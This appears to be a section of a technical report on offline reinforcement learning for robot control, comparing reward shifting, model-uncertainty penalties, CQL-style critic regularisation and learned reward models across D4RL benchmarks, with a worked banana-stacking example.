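The paper's method, PARS, makes two changes to TD3+BC. First, it multiplies all rewards by a large constant and uses layer normalisation. The larger differences in value make the network represent actions in finer detail, so raising a recorded action's value has less effect on distant actions. Second, PARS trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions that are at least 100 times beyond the robot's limits. This encourages values to decrease outside the data. Penalising actions closer to the limits worked less well, probably because it distorted the values of possible actions.

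Across eight AntMaze datasets, PARS averaged 81.6, compared with 20.5 for TD3+BC and 60.6 for the best earlier methods. Its lead on locomotion was small, at 77.3 against 76.3. PARS also used several critics and tuned about ten combinations of settings, so the gains cannot all be attributed to reward scaling. IQL never evaluates unseen actions, yet scaling the rewards raised its score on one of the largest mazes from 13.3 to 36.6. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from more accurate values for recorded actions.

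### When episodes end early

Adding a constant $b$ to every reward adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to every value only if episodes never end. Otherwise, like the constant rewards in the control runs, a positive shift favours long episodes and can change which policy is best. Suppose reaching the goal of a maze gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, reaching it in 10 steps has a return of 0.91, and wandering forever has a return of 0. With $b=1$, the returns are 10.5 and 100, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. With $b=-1$, they are −8.6 and −100, so reaching the goal is still best.

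Researchers often subtract 1 from maze rewards, even though a negative shift should make unseen actions look better. In *Mind the Gap*, Li and colleagues note that some offline algorithms, including CQL, need shifted rewards to perform best even when the true reward is known, and they attribute this to the critic's initial values. This can be only part of the explanation for mazes, because the subtraction is also standard for IQL, which does not compare recorded actions with unseen ones.

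Episodes that end early also complicate the evidence for positive shifts. Sun and colleagues ran their CQL experiments on the hopper and the walker, where a positive shift also rewards staying upright, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to unseen actions.

Potential-based shaping can shift rewards without changing the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which adapts the shift during online training, treats a constant shift as shaping with a constant potential. If $\Phi=-b/(1-\gamma)$, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi-\Phi=b$ to the reward at each ordinary step. At the last step of an episode, it adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ instead, because the potential is zero once the episode ends. In the maze with $b=1$, it adds 100 at the last step, and every policy's return rises by exactly 100. If an episode stops only because of a time limit, the algorithm can keep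 bootstrapping from the episode's last state.

### Rewards with an arbitrary offset

Human comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the reward's constant offset. One reward model might predict rewards between 0 and 1, while another that fits the same answers predicts rewards between −1 and 0. At $\gamma=0.99$, the resulting values differ by 100. The best behaviour may differ between the two models if episodes can end at a fall or a goal. Both models describe the same task if episodes never end, but unseen actions initially look more attractive under the second.

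Distance rewards have an offset that favours unseen actions, because minus a distance is never positive. With Mezghani and colleagues' graph reward, staying at a distance of 3.9 from the goal has a value of −78 at $\gamma=0.95$, so an unseen action with an untrained estimate near zero looks much better. Their policy algorithm had no explicit regulariser, but their logs of random and exploratory motion probably left relatively few actions unseen.

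The offset affects each offline algorithm differently. In IQL, it changes $Q$ and $V$ equally if episodes never end, so the advantages that guide the policy stay the same. In TD3+BC, an offset that raises the average size of $Q$ from 50 to 150 cuts the weight of the Q term to a third, so the policy stays closer to behavior cloning. It is therefore safer to set the offset after deciding whether longer episodes should count as better or worse.

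### MOPO's penalty for model uncertainty

A reward change can also vary from one action to another. In *MOPO* (2020), Yu, Thomas and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state and reward, then use them to generate short imagined trips from recorded states. Each imagined step has the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates the error in the predicted next state, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy trains on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps.

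If $u$ never underestimates the error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model is at most its true return. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_\pi\big\{J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\},$$

where $J$ is the true return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ along the policy's imagined path. MOPO can thus leave the data when the expected gain outweighs the penalty. The bound is loose, however. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the theory gives $\lambda=99$. If $u$ is only 0.01 at every step, then $\epsilon_u=1$ and the bound subtracts 198 from a return that can be at most 100. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$.

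MOPO's practical version of $u$ has no guarantee either. It is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts for its own output. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes this as an estimate of randomness in the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead says MOPO-style methods typically measure disagreement between the networks. The two measures can differ greatly. If one network predicts a position of 0 and another predicts 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, MOPO's original measure is 0.1, while the standard deviation of the two predicted positions is 5.

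MOPO works best with varied data. On a hopper log from many stages of training, it scored 67.5, compared with 49.8 without the penalty and 11.8 for cloning. On hopper-medium-expert, it scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for cloning. Yu and colleagues suspect that a narrow range of actions makes it harder to learn a good model, although they suggest this only for the medium datasets. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to match expert behaviour even when the data contain it.

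A dynamics model's main advantage is that it lets the policy go beyond the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues took a log of the halfcheetah learning to run and replaced its rewards with ones for jumping while running. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 1,070 for the best method without a dynamics model. The new rewards came from a known formula. A learned reward would also have to be accurate for jumps higher than any in the log, and a penalty based only on errors in the next state would not account for errors in that reward.

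Later methods also use the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with PPO, a common policy-learning algorithm, for use on real robots. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) adds a second reward term based on the difference between the learned policy and the behaviour policy.

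### TD3-CVAE's penalty for unfamiliar actions

Without a dynamics model, subtracting a penalty from the recorded rewards would do almost nothing, as Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*. The log has rewards only for recorded actions, and a penalty for unfamiliarity is close to zero for those. MOPO avoids this problem because its imagined steps include unseen actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues instead subtract the penalty $p$ from the value of the next action:

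$$y=r+\gamma\big(Q(s',a')-p(s',a')\big).$$

The actor also maximises $Q-p$ instead of $Q$. If all values were exact, this would produce the same policies as penalising the reward of every action.

TD3-CVAE trains an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions, given the state. The reward penalty for an action is $\beta$ times its squared reconstruction error. Suppose the recorded speeds in some state are all about 0.5, and the autoencoder reconstructs any speed there as 0.5. With $\beta=10$, the penalty is 0.025 for a speed of 0.45 and 1.6 for a speed of 0.9. Since the method rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of 1.6 strongly discourages the policy from choosing 0.9.

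The researchers also tried random network distillation, which ReLOAD uses to score transitions, but its errors were nearly the same for recorded and random actions. On 12 locomotion datasets, TD3-CVAE averaged 50.3 and CQL averaged 52.3. On 12 datasets with a simulated hand, TD3-CVAE averaged 42.6 and CQL averaged 40.3.

The method starts as a change to the reward, but it modifies both the critic's target and the actor's objective. Rezaeifar and colleagues show that it is a limiting case of penalising the policy for diverging from a behaviour model that favours actions with low reconstruction error.

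### Opposite shifts for recorded and unseen actions

Zhang and Tan raise the targets of recorded actions and lower those of unseen ones. An unseen action has no recorded reward or next state, so its target is the critic's current estimate minus the shift:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_k}[Q_k(s',a')]+b_k(s) & (s,a)\in\mathcal D\\[2pt] Q_k(s,a)-b_k(s) & (s,a)\notin\mathcal D.\end{cases}$$

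In practice, the unseen actions are samples from the current policy at recorded states. In the basic version, bi-direction reward shifting (BRS), the shift is the same everywhere. The adaptive version, proximity-based BRS (PBRS), makes it depend on how far the current policy $\pi_k$ is from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$:

$$b_k(s)=c\,\log\!\big(1+e^{D_k(s)}\big),\qquad D_k(s)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\big).$$

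The KL divergence $D_k(s)$ is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as they differ. To estimate it, Zhang and Tan fit a Gaussian policy to the recorded actions and limit the estimate to between 0 and 10. With $c=0.5$, divergences of 0, 3, and 10 give shifts of 0.35, 1.5, and 5.0. The shift is meant to correct the policy strongly where it has drifted far from the data and leave it more freedom elsewhere.

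### Conservative Q-learning as a reward shift

CQL turns out to be a special case of BRS, which Zhang and Tan show from the gradient of its loss. With $y$ as the usual target and $\mu$ as the distribution that selects actions for the penalty, the gradient is

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q-y)\nabla Q\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mu}[\nabla Q]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[\nabla Q].$$

The two terms over recorded actions combine into one:

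$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q-(y+\alpha))\nabla Q\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mu}[\nabla Q].$$

This first term is the gradient of an ordinary squared error whose target is $\alpha$ higher, as if every recorded reward had risen by $\alpha$. For the second term, write $\alpha=Q_k-(Q_k-\alpha)$. At the current critic $Q=Q_k$, it is then the gradient of

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[(Q-(Q_k-\alpha))^2\big],$$

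a squared error that moves the selected actions towards a value $\alpha$ lower. CQL therefore shifts recorded actions by $+\alpha$ and the actions from $\mu$ by $-\alpha$.

Both shifts can apply to the same action, since $\mu$ may select recorded actions too. In a table of values, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}\Big).$$

Suppose the data contain action A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, while $\mu$ selects A 80% of the time and B 20%. The net shift in value is $-\alpha$ for A and $+0.67\alpha$ for B. If $\mu$ matched the data exactly, neither value would change. Recorded actions gain value only if $\mu$ selects them less often than the behaviour policy did.

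### When the best action is missing from the data

A large $\alpha$ can suppress a good action that is missing from the data. Zhang and Tan's theorem applies to CQL with a finite set of actions and a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. If the best action $a^*$ is not in the data, and an update changes the value of every recorded action by less than $\alpha$, the probability of $a^*$ falls.

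This is because the update lowers the estimated value of $a^*$ by $\alpha$, which is more than it can lower the value of any recorded action. Suppose $a^*$ has an estimated value of 5 and the only recorded action has a value of 4, so the policy picks $a^*$ with probability 0.73. With $\alpha=1$, the update lowers the value of $a^*$ to 4. Even if the recorded action's value falls to 3.5, the probability of $a^*$ drops to 0.62.

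Zhang and Tan use the theorem to argue for an adaptive shift, but adaptation does not solve this problem. A policy that favours an unrecorded action is far from the behaviour policy, so $b_k(s)$ is large where it must be small for the policy to favour $a^*$. The log also contains no direct evidence that $a^*$ is better than an unseen action the critic has overrated. Adaptation can relax the constraint once the policy is close to the data again, which leaves more room to improve on the recorded actions.

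### Benchmark results

Zhang and Tan tested PBRS on 12 D4RL datasets. The table shows scores averaged over halfcheetah, hopper and walker. UWAC, an earlier method, gives less weight to uncertain training targets.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Expert | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRS | 74.0 | 80.2 | 95.9 | 108.7 | 89.7 |
| CQL | 66.6 | 74.5 | 96.2 | 105.1 | 85.6 |
| IQL | 64.0 | 70.9 | 95.9 | 104.8 | 83.9 |
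| TD3+BC | 63.8 | 62.4 | 99.6 | 104.9 | 82.7 |
| UWAC | 56.2 | 28.3 | 61.4 | 103.9 | 62.4 |
| MOPO | 50.9 | 58.5 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 61.9 |
| TD3-CVAE | 55.8 | 35.8 | 94.2 | – | – |

PBRS beat CQL on 11 of the 12 datasets, with the largest gains on medium and medium-replay data. The exception was halfcheetah-medium-expert, where PBRS scored 66.5, CQL 74.5 and TD3+BC 90.7. A later paper by the same researchers lists CQL's score on this dataset as 87.7, which would raise its overall average to 86.7, and leaves its other 11 scores unchanged.

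The comparison with TD3-CVAE is probably unfair, because its scores come from the 2021 paper, which appears to have used an older version of the datasets. Zhang and Tan also chose $c$ separately for each dataset from four values. A small $c$ usually worked better on low-quality data and a large one on expert data, but someone who can't run the policy has to guess which value to use.

The results don't isolate the benefit of adapting the shift, because CQL, which Zhang and Tan treat as the constant-shift version, also selects its penalised actions differently. Running PBRS with a constant shift would be a cleaner test, but their main results do not include it. On walker data, PBRS chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did, and its gap in value between recorded and unseen actions was smaller. Its higher scores on those datasets suggest that unseen actions do not need extremely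 low values.

### A trust region from a reward term

In *An Implicit Trust Region Approach to Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang and Tan use a reward change to limit how much the policy moves in each update. They start with BRAC, an older method that subtracts $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the behaviour policy, and add this term to each recorded reward:

$$\tau\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)},\qquad 0\le\tau\le1 .$$

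The term is negative for actions that the new policy chooses less often than the behaviour policy did, and positive for those it chooses more often. Rewarding departures from the data looks like the opposite of regularisation. To see its effect, define $Q'_k=Q_k-\tau\alpha\log(\pi_k/\pi_\beta)$, which removes the added term from the values. The policy update then becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q'_k(s,a)]-\tau\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)-(1-\tau)\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

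A share $\tau$ of the original penalty now keeps the policy close to its previous version $\pi_k$, and the rest keeps it close to the data. With $\tau=0.3$, 70% of the penalty is still for moving away from the behaviour policy. Smaller policy updates reduce the harm from a single bad value estimate, because errors from successive updates partly average out.

The method, called iTRPO, averaged 79.3 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 74.4 for the best alternative and 71.8 for CQL. On the 12 datasets that Zhang and Tan also used for PBRS, iTRPO averaged 93.7 and PBRS averaged 89.7. Two datasets, hopper-medium and halfcheetah-medium-expert, account for all of that lead. Removing the added reward term lowered scores on most tasks, especially those with low-quality data, so the improvement does not come from BRAC alone.

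iTRPO's scores on six AntMaze datasets add up to 434.9, although the printed total is 418.5. Both totals exceed IQL's 392.4. PARS later scored a total of 534.9 on the same datasets.

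## How learned rewards compare and combine with actor and critic regularisation

Zhang and Tan contrast reward engineering with regularisation. This contrast fits modified rewards but not learned ones, which supply the reward values that the critic trains on. A learned reward might still make a regulariser more or less necessary in practice, and a few experiments provide some evidence on this.

### What each one needs and corrects

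| | Learned reward | Actor regularisation | Critic regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Annotations, comparisons, demonstrations, instructions or goals | Recorded actions and a reward for every step | Recorded actions and a reward for every step |
| Reduces | Gaps in the reward | The policy's use of overrated actions | The overrating itself |
| Cannot repair | Overrated actions, poor coverage | Wrong rewards, poor coverage | Wrong rewards, poor coverage |
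| Main settings | Choice of reward model, scale and offset of its output | Weight on copying the data | Size of the penalty, or $\tau$ in IQL |
| Main cost | People's time, again for each new task | Little extra computation | Often much more computation |
| Guarantee | None for an ordinary reward model | CRR improves on the behaviour policy if values are exact and stored in a table | CQL's value estimate for its policy is no higher than the true value |

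The entry on computation follows *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023), which explains that critic regularisation usually amounts to a game where the policy searches for highly valued actions while the critic lowers their values. IQL is an exception and belongs in both regularisation columns because it limits both the critic and the actor to recorded actions.

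The regularisers' guarantees hold for whatever reward the critic receives. With a learned reward, they extend to the real task only if something limits the reward's error. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of up to 0.05 per step can change a policy's return by up to 5. If CQL's estimate for its policy is 12, its guarantee puts the return under the learned reward at 12 or more, and the true return at 7 or more. With an error of up to 0.12 per step, the guaranteed true return would fall to 0. A pessimistic reward model such as the one in PDS would remove the need to subtract this error, provided its own assumptions hold.

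### The same learned reward with and without actor regularisation

Konyushkova and colleagues ran the most direct test. On each of their four simulated arm tasks, they trained two algorithms, CRR and D4PG, once with the true rewards and once with a reward model's predictions. D4PG is an actor-critic algorithm designed for online learning. Its actor moves towards whatever action the critic rates highest, whether or not the log contains it.

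| Algorithm | True rewards | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CRR | Clearly better than D4PG | Reasonably high scores on all four tasks, close to those with true rewards |
| D4PG | Reasonable scores on two tasks, above zero on the other two | No useful policy on any task |

They suggest that CRR tolerates reward errors because it uses the reward only to train the critic, and trains its actor with a loss similar to behaviour cloning. D4PG's actor also learns about rewards only through its critic, so of these two reasons, only the actor's loss distinguishes CRR from D4PG.

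Copying the data could matter so much because a reward error too small to matter within the data can push an unregularised actor outside it. Suppose the recorded joint speeds in some state lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and all of them are equally good. The reward model gives slightly higher rewards to faster motion, so the critic estimates a value of 0.80 for a speed of 0.4 and 0.84 for a speed of 0.6. If the critic extrapolates linearly, it estimates 0.92 for a speed of 1.0. D4PG's actor then moves to 1.0, where the outcome is unknown. CRR copies the speed of 0.6 more often than 0.4, which does no harm because both are equally good.

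In this experiment, Konyushkova and colleagues used only one reward model and four tasks with the same arm. They call their explanation intuitive and ask for further investigation. D4PG also did worse with the true rewards, so reward errors cannot account for the whole gap. The algorithms may differ in other ways. In the paper that introduced CRR, Wang and colleagues gave both algorithms the same kind of critic, but D4PG had smaller networks, which worked better for it. Its training targets also used the policy's average action, while CRR's used random samples from the policy. Adding a cloning term to D4PG would test the explanation more cleanly, as would training CQL on the same predicted rewards, because CQL regularises the critic but not the actor.

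### Two successes without an explicit regulariser

Other learned rewards have worked well without any offline regulariser. Cabi and colleagues used an algorithm similar to D4PG on their real robot, without cloning or any correction for offline data, and the robot lifted objects in 80% of trials under normal conditions. Their critic was distributional, which means it predicted the distribution of possible returns and not only the average. With an ordinary critic, lifting success fell to 30%. But the type of critic doesn't explain why D4PG failed on the simulated arm, because D4PG's critic is also distributional.

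Mezghani and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, another online algorithm, with their graph distances as the reward. Their experiments come close to comparing a learned reward with a regulariser. Two of the earlier methods they tested against kept the sparse goal reward and added artificial failures for actions outside the log, which is a form of critic regularisation. The graph reward without such failures did better overall on every task.

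That comparison doesn't show which of the two matters more, because the methods used different discount factors and nobody tested the graph reward with artificial failures added. The regulariser may also have been weaker than intended. In the published pseudocode, each artificial transition has a reward of 0 but keeps the next state that the recorded action led to. Unless the program marks these transitions as final, the critic's target is the discounted value of that next state instead of 0. If the next state is worth 0.9 and $\gamma=0.99$, the artificial failure gets a target of about 0.89.

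### Whether coverage explains the difference

The three studies used very different data. Konyushkova and colleagues used logs from Wang and colleagues, who made each log from three training runs of an agent learning that task with the help of human demonstrations. Cabi and colleagues had 193 hours of robot data from many tasks, including random motion. Two of Mezghani and colleagues' three logs came from random actions, and the maze episodes also began at random positions. Data with such broad coverage leave fewer actions for a critic to overrate. Broad coverage therefore plausibly acted as a regulariser in the two successes, but this is an inference, since none of the three studies varied both the data and the regulariser.

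The need for broad coverage would also explain why Cabi and colleagues' policy never lifted anything when it trained only on lifting episodes. The log contained about 8,500 such episodes, roughly as many as each of the simulated arm's logs, so in both studies an unregularised algorithm failed on a similar amount of data from one task. However, the full store was also more than four times as large as the lifting data, so variety was not the only difference.

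Other explanations are possible. Cabi and colleagues repaired their reward model between rounds of running the policy on the robot. Those rounds also gave them data on the results of overrated actions, which corrects extrapolation error as online learning does. The D4PG agent on the simulated arm had neither the repairs nor the new data.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested the effect of coverage directly, though with known rewards. They used nine exploration strategies, one purely random, to collect data in simulated environments without rewards. They then labelled each log with the reward for a chosen task and trained five algorithms on it: behaviour cloning, TD3+BC, CRR, CQL and plain TD3, which has no offline regulariser. Each log normally held a million transitions, and each result was averaged over 10 training runs.

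Plain TD3 usually did better than all three regularised algorithms on the exploratory data. TD3+BC did best on a task when the data came from an agent that had been learning that task. Replacing a fairly small share of this task data with exploratory data let TD3 match the score that TD3+BC reached on the task data alone. On tasks other than the one in the log, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. TD3+BC and cloning gained much less from the mixture, probably because they keep the policy close to the data, and a mixture of unrelated behaviours is a poor guide to any one task.

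More exploration doesn't always produce better data. When a simulated arm had to reach a target, random actions gave better data than any of the exploration strategies, which spent too much time far from the workspace. On a running task, even the best policies trained on exploratory data were well short of optimal.

These results strengthen the coverage explanation most for Mezghani and colleagues' walker, because they took its log from this same collection. They also agree with the comparison of D4PG and CRR by Wang and colleagues. These are some of their scores with true rewards:

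| Task | Cloning | D4PG | CRR, exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 417 | 939 | 901 |
| Cheetah, running | 407 | 308 | 577 |
| Robot hand, inserting a ball | 385 | 154 | 625 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 1 | 586 |
| Humanoid, running down a corridor | 220 | 4 | 918 |

D4PG does well on the walker, which has few joints, but fails on the humanoid, which has many. With more joints to move, a log of a given size covers a much smaller share of the possible actions. Wang and colleagues likewise presume that algorithms of this kind succeed offline when the data cover the states and actions well.

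The table also suggests that keeping a regulariser is safer for someone who can't test policies, unless the data are known to be broad. CRR scores 38 points lower than D4PG on the walker, but D4PG scores almost nothing on the humanoid.

However, the survival instinct offers less protection against a bad reward when the data are broad. Collecting more varied data can therefore reduce the need for a regulariser but increase the need for an accurate reward.

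### When actor and critic regularisation coincide

If the data do call for a regulariser, the choice between actor and critic may matter less than it seems. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that one form of each leads to the same policy. The actor-regularised form, one-step reinforcement learning, estimates the values $Q^\beta$ of the behaviour policy $\beta(a|s)$ and improves on that policy once, with a penalty for moving away from it. The critic-regularised form resembles CQL and keeps re-estimating values as the policy $\pi$ changes.

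Their proof uses a critic that treats values somewhat like probabilities and trains with a cross-entropy loss. When the penalty has a weight of 1, the terms for a single action with target $y$ combine into

$$-\beta y\log Q+(\beta y+\pi)\log(Q+1),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $Q=y\,\beta/\pi$. The critic thus raises the value of actions that the current policy picks less often than the data do, and lowers the others. To compute the next target, it averages these values over the current policy, which multiplies each by $\pi$ and cancels the division. What remains is an average over the behaviour policy. After enough updates,

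$$Q(s,a)=Q^\beta(s,a)\,\frac{\beta(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

Suppose the data contain action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, with behaviour values of 5 and 9. If the current policy picks A 40% of the time and B 60%, the critic gives A a value of $5\times0.8/0.4=10$ and B a value of $9\times0.2/0.6=3$. The current policy's average value is $0.4\times10+0.6\times3=5.8$, the same as the behaviour policy's, $0.8\times5+0.2\times9$.

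The actor maximises the average logarithm of the critic's value, which is now

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log Q^\beta(s,a)+\log\beta(a|s)-\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

This is exactly the one-step objective, and its last two terms penalise the policy for departing from the data. The best policy picks each action in proportion to $\beta\,Q^\beta$, so it picks A 69% of the time and B 31%. It picks B more often than B appears in the data, but it still mostly copies the data.

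The derivation does not depend on whether the reward is correct. If a reward model gives a hovering arm the value of a finished stack, both forms learn the same faulty policy. The formula also shows that a learned reward can unintentionally change the strength of regularisation. Adding 1 to every reward at $\gamma=0.99$ raises the two values to 105 and 109, and the policy then picks A 79% of the time, almost as often as A appears in the data. Human comparisons of equally long clips do not determine this offset, so two reward models that fit the same answers could produce policies that differ in how closely they copy the logged data.

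The theorem requires a finite set of states and actions, exact targets, positive rewards, episodes that never end, and a penalty weight of exactly 1. It also doesn't cover actor regularisers that re-estimate values as the policy changes. Eysenbach and colleagues explicitly exclude TD3+BC, and CRR's critic also bootstraps from the current policy. IQL with $\tau=0.5$ would come closer, because its critic then estimates the behaviour policy's values, but $\tau$ is usually set higher. An earlier abstract of the paper, *A Connection between Actor Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), makes the broader suggestion that the reported advantages of either type of regularisation may owe more to implementation details than to real superiority.

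In small grid worlds that met the assumptions, the two forms chose actions with almost identical probabilities. Ordinary CQL breaks the assumptions, but it still behaved like one-step learning at a moderate penalty weight of 10. In a grid designed to mislead one-step learning, both methods moved away from the high reward in some of the same cells. On the vast majority of 100 similar grids, their choices agreed far more often than expected by chance.

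On four D4RL datasets, CQL's policy moved closer to the recorded actions during training, although its actor's loss had no term encouraging this. On medium-replay data, the policy began to move away again late in training. Regularising the actor directly cut the squared distance from the recorded actions to about a third. One-step learning underestimated its policy's return on all four datasets, whereas CQL overestimated its policy's return on two. CQL's guarantee requires a larger penalty than people use in practice, so it may not hold for the settings that score best.

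### Several rewards with several algorithms

Most papers on reward learning choose one offline algorithm and vary the reward. *Robometer* compares three reward sources with IQL, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) also uses IQL to compare its preference rewards with other models' rewards. *SR-Reward* (2025) uses two algorithms to test a reward learned from demonstrations, but both build on IQL and a close relative. *HALO* (2025) trains robot navigation policies on one preference reward with both TD3+BC and IQL. These designs can show which reward works better with a given regulariser, but not whether the reward makes the regulariser unnecessary.

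Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, varied both. They hired about 100 people with no background in robotics to compare recorded clips, and also generated answers with a script that knew the true reward. From each set of answers they trained a plain reward model and a transformer that can weight the steps of a clip. They then trained IQL, CQL and TD3+BC on all four learned rewards and on the true one. These are the average scores over three groups of D4RL datasets:

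| Datasets | Algorithm | True reward | Script, plain | Script, transformer | People, plain | People, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| | CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| | TD3+BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| | CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| | TD3+BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
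| Simulated hand | IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| | CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| | TD3+BC | 14.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

IQL is the most consistent of the three algorithms, keeping more than 80% of its true-reward average with every learned reward in all three groups of datasets. On locomotion with people's answers and the plain model, CQL keeps only 64% and TD3+BC 68%. With the transformer instead of the plain model, TD3+BC keeps 94% and IQL 85%. All three algorithms are regularised, so having a regulariser isn't enough to make a learned reward work. IQL may be more consistent because its critic avoids unrecorded actions and its actor copies recorded ones, but the experiment doesn't isolate either feature.

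The best reward model also depends on the algorithm. When reward models are trained on people's answers, using the transformer instead of the plain model raises TD3+BC's locomotion average by 20 points and lowers IQL's by 4. The reversal is largest on hopper-medium-replay, where the transformer lowers IQL's score from 87.1 to 22.7 and raises CQL's from 1.8 to 53.0. Each score is an average of only three runs, so part of this may be chance. Still, a result with one offline algorithm is weak evidence that a reward model will work with another. Tests of SURE's label selection were more reassuring, but they used exact labels.

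On the simulated hand, CQL scores about 40 points higher with every learned reward than with the true reward. Nearly all of the gain comes from the three expert datasets, where CQL scored around zero with the true reward and over 100 with each learned one. These datasets contain excellent behaviour to copy, so the cause is probably the scale of the rewards. CQL's penalty is equivalent to a fixed shift in the reward, and a shift of 5 has a much larger effect when values are around 10 than when they are around 1,000. If the learned rewards were much smaller than the true ones, the penalty would have had more effect and kept the policy closer to the expert. Rescaling the true reward would test this.

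The TD3+BC row for locomotion also needs some caution. Its true-reward scores on the three walker datasets match IQL's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake.

*Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats this kind of comparison with more reward models and the same three algorithms, using the answers that Yuan and colleagues collected. Neither study includes an algorithm without a regulariser. No experiment found for this report compares reward learning and regularisation as alternatives on equal terms. Such a test would need true, learned and uninformative rewards, algorithms with and without regularisation, and both narrow and broad data.

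### Choosing a reward and a regulariser

The table gives a starting point for five common situations. Its rows combine results from separate experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Situation | Reward source | Regulariser | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow expert data | Often none; otherwise similarity to a demonstration | Cloning, then IQL or TD3+BC | Does any reward beat cloning and zero rewards? |
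| Broad unlabelled data | Annotations from across the log, including failures | IQL by default; plain TD3 if policies can be tested | Does the log reach the states that the task needs? |
| Few reward labels | A reward model that also trains on the unlabelled part | CRR or IQL | Does it beat zero-filling and the labelled part alone? |
| Human comparisons | A Bradley-Terry model or ranked lists | IQL, then a second algorithm | Do episodes differ in length, so that the offset matters? |
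| Goals | Hindsight labels with a learned distance | A cloning term, unless the data are exploratory | Do short distances pass through walls or other barriers? |

Consider a log of 8,000 episodes in which a robot arm tries to stack a banana. Most of the episodes come from policies that were still learning the task. Someone has marked 300 episodes as successes, and nobody can run a new policy until the final test. This is a case with few labels, and the data are too narrow to train a policy without a regulariser.

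Episode lengths are worth checking before building a reward model. In the simulated arm's logs, every episode shorter than 400 steps was a success, and only its last 20 steps earned a reward. In logs like these, episode length is enough to recover nearly all the reward labels, so a reward model would add little. But if the operators had also stopped many failed attempts early, length would not reliably indicate success.

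The next step is to train a reward model, for example with TGR-i, and label the log. Here the way episodes end can cause trouble. If a successful episode really ends 20 steps after success, finishing the stack is worth

$$\frac{1-0.99^{20}}{1-0.99}=18.2 .$$

If the reward model gives 0.3 to a banana held just above the stack, hovering for 200 steps is worth $0.3\times86.6=26$, so the best policy is to hover. CRR would not prevent this, because the log contains plenty of hovering. Treating success as a lasting state fixes the problem, since finishing is then worth 100 and hovering forever only 30. This fix is appropriate only for episodes known to be successes.

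After training CRR on the labelled log, the critic's values help distinguish the two kinds of error. With rewards between 0 and 1, no action can be worth more than 100. If a critic with no built-in upper limit gives the policy's actions values of 140, no reward labels could justify them, and the critic has probably overestimated unrecorded actions. Wang and colleagues observed overestimated values with CRR too, and found that it then copies more of the poor actions in the log. The natural response is stronger regularisation or a switch to IQL. If all values stay below 100 but some of the most highly valued recorded steps show the arm hovering, the reward model is at fault, and someone should annotate those steps and retrain it.

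The final test should compare the resulting policy with two controls, one cloned from the 300 successes and one trained using CRR with zero reward on all unmarked episodes. If there is time for only a few dozen trials on the robot, they should be used for these comparisons, with a person judging whether the banana is on the stack.
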